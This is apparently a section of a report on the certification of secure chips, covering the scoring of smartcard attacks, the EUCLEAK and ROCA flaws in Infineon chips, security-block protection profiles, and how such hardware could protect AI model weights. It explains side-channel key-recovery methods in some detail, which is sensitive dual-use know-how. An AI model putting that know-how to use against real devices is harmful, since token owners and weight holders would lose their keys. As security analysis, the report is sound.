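Thiebeauld (2015), head of the security company eShard, scored an attack on a secure element in the workshop talk *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?* The attacker recovers a complete key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, by statistically analyzing many measurements, much as in the byte-by-byte power analysis of a bank card.

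| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, in the moderate band. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31, so the product fails.

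The current table gives the same result, because every category in the example still has the same number of points. The points were also the same in the much older version 2.0, which Merle presented on behalf of JHAS in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*. Unlike version 2.0, the current table has categories for fewer than 30 samples and more than four months, and it splits the old "low" band into basic and enhanced-basic. It also raises the points for closely guarded open samples, from 4 to 5 for sensitive and from 6 to 9 for critical.

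Today, however, a laboratory might use a profiled attack, which first trains a machine-learning model to recognize how the chip leaks, using a copy whose key the attacker knows. ENISA notes that such attacks can defeat implementations that resist unprofiled methods. If the developer guards the copy at the "sensitive" level and everything else stays the same, the attack scores 26 + 5 = 31, which is high enough for the chip to pass. But if an attacker could do the same without the copy for 26 points, the lower score counts and the chip still fails.

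Evaluators may also find that the attack is impossible without the copy. In that case, if the copy is not publicly available and the developer formally declares that no chip in use offers the same function, the attack counts as not practical and the chip passes. Evaluators must also consider whether attackers could learn from a similar product on open sale. If that product's usefulness to attackers is not yet public knowledge, it could reduce the points for the copy from 5 to 2 and the total to 28.

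Six of the original 26 points come from the need for critical design information. If that information leaked, the attack would score 20, and the chip would resist only attackers of basic potential. The table therefore gives credit for secrecy, although ENISA, when discussing software attacks, rejects "security by obscurity" as a valid defence. The justification is that auditors inspect the sites where the developer keeps the information. A theft from one of those sites could still lower the scores of many attacks at once.

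The nine points for exploitation depend on each card having its own key. If all the cards shared a master key, the script would already contain it, so exploitation would earn no points and the attack would score 17. Model weights resemble a master key in this respect, because someone who has copied them from one server does not need to attack another.

### Why smartcards have their own table

The general Common Criteria methodology also scores attacks, but gives one score for the whole attack. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the two methods for GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and runs certification schemes. The general methodology gives up to 19 points for time, 11 for knowledge, 10 for "window of opportunity", 9 for equipment and 8 for expertise.

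Window of opportunity measures how difficult it is to get access to the product. This makes little sense for a bank card, which an attacker can own and keep in a laboratory for as long as necessary, so the smartcard table counts the samples an attack requires instead. It also divides time more finely, because the difference between a week and a month matters to someone who wants to empty stolen cards before the bank blocks them.

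The separate score for exploitation helps the banks and governments that rely on certificates, which need to know both how hard the first demonstration is and how easily others could repeat it once somebody has published the script. Merle adds that smartcards attract intensive research, that attacks on them improve very quickly, and that powerful attacks are not necessarily expensive.

Because the table fits smartcards so closely, it is harder to use for other products. According to O'Donoghue, evaluators apply it to products it was never intended for, because few accepted alternatives exist. He contrasts smartcards, which often share keys and are hard to update, with the trusted execution environments in larger chips. These usually have a different key in each device, receive regular patches, and face remote attacks more than physical ones, and the number of samples hardly matters in a remote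 attack.

The table also adds few points for combining several weaknesses in one attack. O'Donoghue's example is an exploit of Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that needed four separate vulnerabilities, each of which scored 6 to 8 points for identification by itself. Evaluators score the whole path once instead of adding these scores together. They normally take the highest category for expertise, knowledge and equipment, so only the time accumulates. Even if the chain took more than a month, it would get only about 11 points for identification: 5 for time, 5 for an expert and 1 for standard equipment.

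### JHAS and its confidential list

JHAS grew out of an informal industry group called the International Security Certification Initiative. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, Eurosmart now operates JHAS, and its director, Laurent di Russo, works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. The scoring rules therefore involve the same conflict of interest as the protection profile, although government agencies also contribute. An earlier edition of the rules, Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), credits agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

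The group's decisions about new attacks can change a chip's score even though the chip stays the same. At first, the time and expertise that went into inventing an attack count towards identification. Later, a certification body decides that the attack is mature, and JHAS coordinates that date across countries. From then on, evaluators count only the work of applying the attack to the product they are evaluating. A chip that passed when an attack was new may fail a few years later. Thiebeauld therefore considered a certificate valid only on the day of issue, and saw no obvious rule for managing the risk afterwards.

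The public rules outline nine families of attack, and evaluators must consider all of them for every product. Seven largely overlap with the threats in the protection profile. The other two are software attacks and attacks on the separation between applications. The rules treat software errors more strictly than physical weaknesses, because a product generally can't pass until the developer has corrected every software error the evaluators found.

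ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for details and sample scores. One obvious reason for confidentiality is that a detailed description of an attack is close to the script that identification produces, so publishing it would spare attackers much of their work. Commercial interests matter as well. Schröder explains in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that JHAS based its sample scores on theoretical designs with publicly known countermeasures, partly to protect hardware developers. Boswell lists stolen ideas, poached staff and damaged reputations among the risks of working together on attacks.

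Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the list or compete with those who have it. *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発* (2010), an account by the Japanese research institute AIST of its work on evaluating embedded systems, describes chip evaluation as a European monopoly and the European criteria as a major barrier for Japanese companies. Japan set up its own industry group, linked to JHAS.

At least one related scheme, which certifies chips in connected devices, is more open. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), written for that scheme, is public, and anyone may share it. Members of GlobalPlatform's attack expert group must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

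### How much of the score is judgement

The categories have sharp boundaries, and evaluators often argue about which side an attack falls on. In the AES example, bespoke equipment in both phases would raise the score from 26 to 30. If exploitation also took two days instead of one afternoon, the total would be 31 and the chip would pass. An attack that needs the same machine in both phases may also lose four points if the machine's price falls from €210,000 to €190,000.

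Much of the score is estimated. Evaluators often don't carry out the exploitation phase, and they may stop after recovering part of a key if they can show how an attacker would get the rest. They must judge how hard the attack would be for someone outside the laboratory who lacks the procedures they have developed over years of similar evaluations. If they used open samples, they must also estimate how hard the attack would be without them. ENISA warns that evaluators who underestimate how much the samples helped may fail a product unfairly.

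The developer sees the calculation and can challenge it before certification. If the developer disputes a sound extrapolation, the laboratory has to run extra tests, which must not replace other planned attacks. If the two cannot agree, the certification body decides. This rule matters because the developer usually pays the laboratory. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016) reports that in some countries the developer also pays the certification body, although ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency where Lomne worked, certifies products free of charge.

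There seems to be no published trial in which several laboratories independently scored the same attack on the same chip, so it is hard to say how consistently they score attacks. The Joint Interpretation Library assumes that certification bodies will keep ratings consistent within and between countries. The EU version omits that sentence and leaves the coordination to the EUCC scheme. In 2012, Boswell called consistency between national schemes, laboratories and individual evaluations a challenge, and said that detailed technical examples help.

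The nearest public test took place in France in 2019, when all ten laboratories licensed for a simpler French scheme attacked the same device, an encrypted USB drive called WooKey. *Inter-CESTI* (2020), by ANSSI and the participating laboratories, describes the exercise. ANSSI deliberately gave hardware tests to software specialists and software tests to hardware specialists. Several laboratories examined the drive's start-up code by different methods, including voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and formal analysis, and found relevant attacks. The exercise is decent evidence of the laboratories' skill but little evidence of whether they score attacks consistently, since they had different tasks. It also excluded lasers and focused ion beams as too expensive for the scheme.

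Certification bodies also test laboratories in other ways. ANSSI's certification centre holds a challenge every year, and IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]* describes how Japan's certification body is helping to develop sample smartcards to test laboratories' skill at penetration testing. Laboratories that can break a sample card may still disagree about whether the attack should score 30 points or 31.

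The table's maximum values add up to 76 points, or 82 with the extra points for the package, but every score from 31 upward gets the same rating. For example, an expert might spend six weeks developing an attack with a high-end focused ion beam, fewer than ten chips and documents available under a non-disclosure agreement. Identification then scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for knowledge and 5 for equipment, a total of 17. If another expert needs several days on the same kind of machine to repeat the attack, that adds 4 for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment, which brings the total to 31. A chip with this known weakness can therefore still receive an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, although the attack is probably within the means of the crime syndicates in RAND's OC3 class.

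## EUCLEAK and other flaws found in certified chips

On 3 September 2024, the French security company NinjaLab published an attack that extracts private keys from Infineon's certified security chips. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) traced the attack to a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library that was more than 14 years old. By his count, chips with the flawed code had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in that time.

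### A secret number inverted in variable time

The flaw affects ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that login tokens, passports and computers use to prove their identity. The chip holds a private key *d*. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, it does the following:

1. It picks a random secret number *k*, called the nonce, for this signature only.
2. It multiplies a fixed public point on an elliptic curve by *k* and takes the x-coordinate of the result as *r*.
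3. It computes *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*, where *N* is a public number that belongs to the curve.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who learns the nonce *k* for a single signature can compute the private key by rearranging the last equation to *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*, since the other values on the right are public.

The third step needs *k*⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *N*. Infineon's library computed it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder. The number of divisions depends on the input. Modulo 101, for example, inverting 10 takes two divisions and inverting 37 takes six. The time per division also varied, because part of each division took time proportional to the difference in bit length between the two numbers.

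Infineon had partly anticipated such a leak. The chip multiplied the nonce *k* by a random mask *m*, inverted the product *k*′ = *mk* mod *N*, and then removed the mask. If the mask had been as long as the nonce (256 bits), *k*′ would have revealed nothing about *k*. But it was only 32 bits long and always odd, which leaves 2³¹ (about two billion) possible masks, few enough for a computer to try them all. For each mask, the attacker calculates the corresponding nonce and private key, then checks the result against the public key.

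### From a practice card to a cloned YubiKey

Roche targeted the YubiKey 5, a widely used login token built around Infineon's SLE78 chip. The token never reveals its private keys, so he could not compare his measurements with known secrets. He therefore bought a programmable smartcard from the manufacturer Feitian that contained a similar chip, loaded his own keys, and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions during 1,000 signatures.

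The Feitian card could also verify signatures, which requires inverting a public number. Infineon had not masked this inversion, presumably because it involves no secret, so Roche could study the algorithm unmasked. He then tested whether the signing operation used a short mask by trying every mask of up to 32 bits on ten recordings. In eight of them, exactly one mask fitted the observed timings.

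Roche's first attempt to recover the nonce from the leak failed in 2023, and he closed the project that summer. When he returned to it in early 2024, he found that the timings also revealed how many steps each division took and often the sign of an intermediate result. In his final method, a computer guesses *k*′ a few bits at a time, starting with the most significant. For each guess, it simulates the first divisions, predicts their timings, and discards the guess if they do not match the recording.

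The attack worked on a YubiKey 5Ci in April 2024. In the slides for a talk that October, Roche (2024) reported that he had recorded 200 signatures, selected the six easiest to analyse, and succeeded with five, though one would have been enough. The measurements took a few minutes once he had opened the token's case, and the calculations took about 24 hours. He thought more engineering could reduce the calculations to less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used a better oscilloscope on the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have worked.

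A thief would still need to take the token, open it, and ideally return it before the owner noticed. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) adds that the attacker may need the victim's username, password or PIN. The token has a separate key for each website, so the attacker would need separate recordings for each targeted account. Yubico rated the flaw moderate, at 4.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

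The affected products included the YubiKey 5 series with firmware older than 5.7, and the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module, with firmware older than 2.4. An attacker needs an authentication key to make the YubiHSM 2 sign anything. Roche also listed Infineon's trusted platform modules (TPMs), the chips that check a computer's software as it starts. He found the same kind of inversion in a TPM but did not extract a key from one. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that its whole range was vulnerable.

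Yubico warned that an attacker could recover the attestation key from a YubiKey and build a fraudulent token that produces valid attestation statements. This matters particularly for trusting hardware remotely.

### Why about 80 evaluations missed the flaw

Roche gives no attack-potential score, but the attack appears to fall short of the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Even if evaluators allowed more than four months, several kinds of expert and specialised equipment for identification, and a week, an expert and the same equipment for exploitation, the total would be only 28. A laboratory that had found this attack should therefore have failed the smartcard chips. The TPMs claimed only AVA_VAN.4, so they might have passed on such a generous estimate.

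Infineon, the laboratories and the certification bodies seem to have published no explanation, so the possible explanations have to rest on what Roche found and on how evaluations normally work.

The first is the reuse of earlier results. Roche's later slides, *EUCLEAK* (2025), break down the evaluations by chip family and list the new library versions he knew of by March 2025.

| Infineon chip family | Chip models | Certification reports | Maintenance reports | New library version |
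|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 90 nm (includes the YubiKey 5's chip) | 11 | 41 | 19 | None |
| 16-bit, 65 nm | 3 | 19 | 7 | 2.09.002 |
| Arm SC300, 40 and 65 nm | 3 | 16 | 1 | 3.05.002 and 3.35.001 |
| Armv8-M, 28 nm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.08.001 |

The 77 certification reports cover only 18 chip models, so many were repeat evaluations, in which a laboratory may rely on its earlier work. Infineon also carried the same inversion method from one chip family to the next. Evaluators therefore examined the inversion afresh far fewer times than "about 80 evaluations" suggests. Reuse can explain why an error survived for so long, but not why the first evaluators accepted the code.

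The focus of the tests may explain that better. Evaluators start from known attacks, and Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of the Euclidean algorithm, although researchers had attacked a binary variant. He quotes a 2020 paper that described the ordinary version as safe because nobody had published an attack on it. An evaluator who saw that algorithm protected by a random mask might reasonably have examined it no further. Roche himself turned to the inversion only after finding no weakness in the elliptic-curve multiplication.

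There were warning signs, however. The time taken by the inversion visibly varied between signatures, which Roche found surprising for such a sensitive operation. Cryptographers had also known since 2001 that a few leaked bits from each of several nonces can be enough to recover an ECDSA key. A laboratory with the source code could have seen both the variable-time algorithm and the 32-bit mask.

*Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements*, a blog post by the cryptocurrency wallet seller Tangem, suggests without evidence that evaluators may have concentrated on other operations or lacked sufficiently sensitive equipment. The second explanation is hard to believe, since a licensed laboratory would normally own better equipment than Roche's €10,000 set-up.

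The third explanation is limited time. Roche's project lasted two years, although with long pauses, while a laboratory has only a few months and many other attacks to try. But Roche spent much of his time working out code that evaluators can read. Evaluators did, however, lack a published method for turning the timings into a nonce, and Roche failed to find one at his first attempt even though he understood part of the leak.

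A laboratory may also have noticed the variable timing and considered it too difficult to exploit. Roche says the flaw went unnoticed, but outsiders cannot check this because the evaluation reports are confidential. Reliance on known attacks seems the most plausible explanation for why the flaw passed at first, and reuse for why it kept passing.

### Patches, new certificates and chips that nobody can update

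Roche informed Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German authorities on 19 April 2024, more than four months before he published. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware in May. By 26 July, Infineon had a working patch that lengthened the mask to the full size of the curve. It offered Roche a patched TPM to test, but he declined because he could not confirm the change without the source code. He left the check to the evaluation laboratories.

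Infineon received new certificates fairly quickly. Germany's BSI recertified three of its TPMs with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Secorvo (2024), a German security consultancy, dates the recertification to October. By March 2025, Roche listed nine further certificates at AVA_VAN.5 for Infineon chips, eight German and one Dutch. BSI (2024) issued one of them on 17 December 2024, after an evaluation by TÜViT. That certificate is at EAL6 with additions and is valid for five years.

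A new certificate does not repair a chip already in use. Roche notes that in the vast majority of cases nobody can update the cryptographic library in the field. Yubico prevents firmware updates on its keys, arguing that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. It offered no replacement programme and advised owners to keep physical control of their tokens and to deregister lost ones promptly. A BSI spokesperson told heise online that some other products might also have to be handled through risk management instead of an update. Roche knew of no new library for the oldest chip family, which had the most certification reports.

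A product's vulnerability depended on its software as well as its chip. German identity cards and passports had used SLE78 chips, but BSI concluded that the attack did not work on them because they did not run Infineon's library, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. BSI's conclusion covered only documents in the German market. Roche found several developers of passport software in BSI's certificate database who used the library on Infineon chips, but he did not test any passports.

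Other manufacturers responded unevenly. Swissbit acknowledged in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that its iShield Key 1 was vulnerable when running firmware older than 3.35.0. NinjaLab states that Feitian's current products use Feitian's own library and, to NinjaLab's knowledge, are not affected. STMicroelectronics (2024), a competitor of Infineon, announced that its products with certified side-channel resistance use a different algorithm, which inverts the nonce in constant time. But Secorvo observed in November 2024 that most possibly affected manufacturers had said nothing, and in March 2025 Roche had still seen no public statement from Infineon.

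The security company NCC Group tried to reproduce the attack in late 2024. Kondziela (2025) describes the attempt in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*. The team had two weeks and no time to order a commercial probe, so they soldered a half-millimetre loop of wire by hand under a microscope, amplified its signal, and automated the token's touch button with a relay. They captured the emissions from the inversions but ran out of time before recovering a key. Kondziela writes in a web summary that the team successfully replicated the attack, which is more than the paper supports. The exercise suggests that the measurement is quite easy to repeat using Roche's description, but it provides no evidence about the calculations that follow.

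### ROCA and the Titan key

EUCLEAK was the second serious flaw that researchers had found in Infineon's certified cryptographic code. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017 and affected the generation of RSA keys. A chip should choose the two secret primes of an RSA key as randomly as possible. Infineon's library instead chose primes of the form

*p* = *u* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the smallest primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and only *u* and *a* vary.

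For example, if *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large random prime can leave 48 different remainders when divided by *M*, but this formula produces only 12 of them. The library used a far larger *M*, for which the formula excludes almost all of the possible remainders. The public modulus shows the same pattern, so anyone can recognise an affected key. To break the key, the attacker guesses a prime's remainder and recovers the rest of the prime with Coppersmith's method, which can find a factor once about half of that factor's bits are known. The attacker needs only the public key, not access to the chip.

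The 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key, also by NinjaLab, resembled EUCLEAK more closely. The device contained an NXP chip whose electromagnetic emissions revealed partial information about each ECDSA nonce. The researchers used machine learning to estimate parts of the nonces from recordings of these emissions. They first practised on a programmable NXP card, recovering a known private key from 4,000 signatures, and then needed 6,000 signatures to recover a key from the Titan.

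A few known bits of one nonce narrow down the private key only slightly. But all the signatures depend on the same private key, so lattice reduction can combine the partial information from them to recover it. According to Roche, the Titan attack took about ten hours of access to the device and six hours of calculation. EUCLEAK reduced the access time to minutes because a single well-recorded signature can reveal a whole nonce. NXP's chip family had last received a certificate in 2015, so the Titan attack also illustrates how assurance can become outdated while a product is still on sale.

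### Whether certification predicts resistance

A good test would have equally skilled attackers spend the same amount of time on certified and uncertified chips, but no such trial seems to have been published. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar, Svenda and colleagues, 2023) instead matched certified products to public vulnerability records. Smartcards are a large category of certified products, but it found only two distinct vulnerabilities among them: ROCA, which affected 16 certificates, and the Titan flaw, which affected seven.

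The count may be low because certified chips are hard to break, but few outsiders have the skills and equipment to try, and many chips are difficult to buy in a form that allows experiments. Janovsky and colleagues also warn that not every exploitable vulnerability gets a public record, and chip makers can share attacks confidentially through JHAS. The count predates EUCLEAK, which by Roche's estimate affected several times as many certificates, probably including some that ROCA had already affected. The study also examined whether products that had undergone more scrutiny had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, but excluded smartcards from this analysis because there were so few cases.

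The case against relying on certificates is fairly strong for cryptographic software. Outsiders without the source code found all three flaws after the chips had passed evaluation, some of them repeatedly. The three cases provide much less evidence about the shields and sensors that protect the circuit itself, because none of the attackers had to probe or alter it.

The evidence only partly supports the more favourable reading, that successful attacks are rare, require physical access and lead to orderly repairs. Published attacks are rare, but nobody outside the industry knows how many unpublished ones there are. EUCLEAK and the Titan attack required physical access, whereas ROCA did not. The repair after EUCLEAK was orderly for products still in production, but it left many existing devices vulnerable and their owners poorly informed.

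There is also little evidence of actual harm. GCVE (2024), a vulnerability database, reproduces an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation of EUCLEAK. But CISA recorded the assessment on the day of publication, so it doesn't cover later attacks. An attacker who copies a key and returns the device may also leave no trace.

The effort EUCLEAK required still counts in favour of certified chips. Roche tests secure elements professionally, yet he took two years to break one and nearly abandoned the project. He strongly recommends that people keep using a vulnerable chip rather than switch to a product without a secure element. STMicroelectronics cites its certificates in a bulletin to reassure customers, but also cautions there that no level of certification can guarantee resistance to new or untested attacks.

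A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a chip resists the attacks evaluators knew about, but much weaker evidence that it resists unpublished ones. This limitation is more serious for model weights than for bank cards. An attacker in RAND's OC5 class, years ahead of public knowledge, could have discovered Infineon's timing leak long before Roche did and kept it secret.

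## Certified security blocks inside larger chips

Phone makers have often bought a separate secure element to store the keys a phone uses for payments. Chip designers increasingly put an equivalent block on the same chip as the main processor, which is then called a system-on-chip (SoC). Menda-Shabat's slides for Eurosmart, *Secure Sub-System in System on Chip (SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), describe the same trend for hardware security modules and TPMs.

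The developer of a larger chip can draw the boundary of the target of evaluation around the security block alone. No laboratory could examine a whole phone processor as closely as a smartcard chip, because the processor is far larger and its firmware changes constantly. Qualcomm drew the boundary this way for the Snapdragon 855, a phone processor. In 2019, BSI certified the chip's Secure Processing Unit, which has its own processor and memory, against the profile for stand-alone smartcard chips, so the laboratory had to consider the same threats as for a bank card. The main processor cores, the graphics processor and Android lay outside the boundary.

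A profile written for stand-alone chips does not cover everything that can go wrong between a block and its host. Menda-Shabat described the earlier lack of a suitable profile as a major barrier to adoption. Two groups have written profiles for such blocks, with very different assumptions about the attacker.

### The Dedicated Security Component profile

DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) comes from a group that includes Google, Samsung, two evaluation laboratories and the American and British certification bodies. It covers hardware that has its own firmware and that stores and uses keys for a larger device. The component can be a single block, such as a secure enclave processor, or a trusted execution environment made of software and several pieces of hardware.

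The component must keep keys in protected storage, check who is asking to use them, and destroy them when the device no longer needs them. It must also block debug modes and, if its firmware can change, reject forged or outdated versions. Attestation is optional, so a buyer who needs it has to check whether the security target includes it.

The profile lists probing, physical manipulation and fault injection among the threats, but not power analysis or other side channels. Its main requirement on physical attack covers only faults caused by extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages. Much of the remaining protection depends on the device's holder, who must prevent "prolonged, unsupervised physical access" and promptly revoke the device's credentials if it is lost or stolen. This implies, as DSC-iTC states, that an attacker has only limited access to the device and that its owner is not an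 attacker.

The vulnerability analysis is at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level. Evaluators search public sources for flaws in similar products and, where suitable, test whether the component has them. If exploiting a flaw would take expert skills and an electron microscope, they write a justification instead of running a test. They work from a description of the component's interfaces and do not receive the circuit descriptions and source code that smartcard evaluators do. They also do not inspect the developer's sites.

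The supporting document for the previous version, by DSC-iTC (2024), also lets evaluators watch the developer run tests instead of running the tests themselves. Some tests need a special version of the component because the one on sale gives no access to its low-level functions. Evaluators must make sure that the special version is no more secure than the one on sale and that the developer's tools do not fake results.

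This profile requires "exact conformance", so a developer cannot add any requirement that the profile does not contain, apart from optional procedures for fixing flaws. A company that wanted AVA_VAN.5 for its block would need a second evaluation under another profile.

These choices are reasonable for a phone. A thief has little time before the owner revokes the credentials, and fixed tests are easier to repeat consistently than a points score that depends on judgement. Many countries will also recognise all of this light evaluation but only part of a much harder one, because the CCRA's usual EAL2 limit does not apply to certificates based on collaborative profiles like this one.

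### Eurosmart's secure sub-system profile

Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2022), or PP-0117, applies the smartcard requirements to a block inside a larger chip. Seventeen organisations developed it, including Qualcomm, Samsung, Infineon and several evaluation laboratories. It requires strict conformance to the 2014 smartcard-chip profile and a minimum level of EAL4 with additions including AVA_VAN.5. BSI (2023) certified the current version, 1.8, after a re-evaluation focused on two new optional packages and the move to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. According to Eurosmart (2024), one package covers secure updates and the other ties software to a particular block.

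The block has its own processor and memory, but it normally gets its power and reset signals, and often its clock signal, from the host chip. The profile does not cover the host's design. The security target must describe any way the block's security depends on the host and include matching requirements.

Leaving the host out of the evaluation does not mean trusting it. The 2022 edition describes several ways to attack the block through its host:

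- An attacker can disturb the host's supply voltage or manipulate its power management without knowing where on the chip the block is.
- The host's test and debug connections may offer a route to the block.
- Malicious software on the host can send the block messages that exploit weaknesses in its design.
- The block's emissions may be measurable at the surface of the host chip, without any contact with the block's own wiring.

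The host chip can also help the defender, because its power use mixes with the block's and may make power analysis harder. But Eurosmart says this does not prevent the attack.

One threat absent from the smartcard profile is that an attacker may disturb the block while it starts, so that it loads unauthenticated firmware, accepts wrong hardware settings or takes on a false identity. This matters for attestation, which is worthless if the component that signs the statements started in the wrong state.

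A smartcard chip usually stores everything internally, but a block in a large processor may have to keep its data in a separate memory chip. Encryption stops an attacker from reading or altering the data, but not from putting an old copy back. If a block permits ten wrong PINs and stores the count externally, a thief could copy the encrypted memory, try nine PINs, restore the copy and start again. The profile therefore has optional packages for external memory, which require the block to detect outdated contents as well as altered ones.

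A company can reuse the evaluated block in another chip only if the block's interfaces to the host stay the same and the new chip uses the same manufacturing process at the same production sites. The block's layout, wiring and timing must also stay the same, because the certificate covers a fixed physical design. AI accelerators move to a new process every few years, so their makers would have to pay for a new evaluation of the block fairly often.

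### What BSI-CC-PP-0125 covers

BSI's list of certified profiles also includes BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026, which covers stand-alone security chips but is easy to mistake for a newer sub-system profile. BSI (2026) describes it as a set of optional modules on top of the revised smartcard-chip profile, for developers who want more assurance for particular functions than for the rest of the chip.

Of the five modules, one covers how the chip proves that it is genuine, two cover loading software and data, one covers access to areas of memory, and one covers limits on the factory's test functions. For the functions in a module, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a requirement called ADV_SPM.1. The model defines mathematically what the function must never allow, such as loading code without authorisation. The required resistance to attack is AVA_VAN.5 with or without the modules.

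| | Dedicated Security Component | Secure sub-system (PP-0117) | PP-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Block or group of components in a larger device | Block in a system-on-chip | Stand-alone security chip |
| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.1 | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| Attacker's physical access | Brief; the owner is trusted | Unlimited once the product reaches its user | Unlimited once the product reaches its user |
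| Surrounding chip | Outside the boundary; software must authenticate to the component | Outside the boundary; attackers may use it against the block | None |

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Data-centre companies have developed their own security blocks and published the designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a common root of trust for server processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. It holds the chip's identity keys and measures the firmware as the chip starts, which are the first steps of attestation. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, began as a design for a separate chip and later added a version that can be built into larger chips.

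Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes that a confidential evaluation might miss. If Infineon had published its cryptographic library, any cryptographer could have seen the 32-bit mask behind EUCLEAK.

Publishing a design also affects the attack score, because an attack then gets no points for requiring secret design information unless it also requires the physical layout, which chip makers seldom release. More of the 31 points needed for an AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore have to come from the design's actual resistance to attack. This makes the certificate harder to get, but also less vulnerable to a theft of documents.

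Caliptra has had at least one independent review, in 2023, when Microsoft hired NCC Group to assess version 0.9. Such a review can find errors in the logic and firmware, but it can't measure power use or sensitivity to lasers, which depend on the manufactured chip.

For the same reason, a single Common Criteria certificate could not cover every chip that contains Caliptra. Each chip maker receives the source code and turns it into its own layout for its own manufacturing process. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could leak differently, so each would need its own physical tests. The evaluators could reuse some of the work on the code, much as laboratories reused earlier results for Infineon's library. EUCLEAK showed the risk of such reuse, since an error in shared code would affect every manufacturer.

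### A certified block in an AI accelerator

If an AI accelerator contained a block certified under Eurosmart's profile, with attestation and key storage in the security target, the AI developer's server would check the block's signed statement and then send the block the key for the weights. The certificate would give good reason to believe that a thief with the accelerator in a laboratory could not extract the identity key or the weight key from the block using any attack that the evaluators knew of and scored below 31 points. Without the identity key, it would be much harder to build a fake accelerator that passes attestation.

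A certificate under the Dedicated Security Component profile would justify much less confidence. A cloud company that rents out accelerators owns the hardware, and the profile assumes that the owner is not an attacker. Its remedy for theft is revocation, which works for credentials but cannot recall a copied model.

Even with the stronger certificate, the protection ends when the weights leave the block. If the accelerator holds 100 gigabytes of a large model's weights and the block decrypts one gigabyte per second, decryption takes 100 seconds. That is tolerable when the model is first loaded, but to produce text, the accelerator has to read the weights from its main memory many times a second. The block is far too slow to decrypt them each time, and far too small to hold them or do the model's multiplications.

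The designer can have the block decrypt the weights once and write them to the accelerator's memory, or give the key to a faster encryption circuit elsewhere on the chip. Both options put the decrypted weights outside the certified boundary, and the second also puts the key there. The Dedicated Security Component profile states that when a component releases a key for use elsewhere, what happens to the key outside the component "is out of its control".

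An attacker could then avoid the certified block and look for a flaw in the firmware that manages the accelerator's memory, a debug connection that the manufacturer forgot to disable, or a way to read data moving between the processor and its memory chips. The block's evaluators would have considered the debug connection only as a route into the block, with no reason to test whether it exposed the weights.

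Attestation has a similar gap. The certified block can protect the key that signs a measurement of the accelerator's firmware, but the measurement is only as reliable as the path it takes to the block. If the accelerator's own start-up code measures the firmware and reports the result, an attacker who corrupts that code can make the block sign a false measurement with a genuine key. A block that reads and measures the first firmware itself, before the accelerator runs it, avoids this problem. The signed measurement would still describe only what the accelerator loaded, so it would not show whether an attacker might later exploit a flaw in that firmware.

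An AI developer who buys such an accelerator should therefore ask for the security target as well as the certificate. The security target should show whether the block itself measures the firmware, whether the weight key ever leaves the block and, if so, which circuit receives it. If the key leaves, the receiving circuit and everything that can read the decrypted weights need their own evaluation.

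## Hardware security modules and the release of weight keys

A server that sends the key for a model's weights to approved accelerators has to keep a copy of it. If an attacker can steal the key from the server, the security of the accelerators hardly matters. Banks, certificate authorities and phone companies have the same problem with their most valuable keys, which they keep in hardware security modules (HSMs).

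### How an HSM protects a key

An HSM is usually a card that plugs into a server, or a box on the network with such a card inside. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (Bedrune and Campana, 2019) cites 2017 prices of $9,500 to $29,500 for three models.

In a typical high-end design, a fine mesh of conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board, and hard resin covers the mesh. A monitoring circuit, which runs on a battery when the server is off, measures the mesh continuously. Drilling through the mesh breaks or short-circuits a track, and the circuit then erases the keys. Sensors also trigger erasure when they detect abnormal voltages or temperatures. Cold is a particular danger because a chilled memory chip can keep its contents for a while after losing power.

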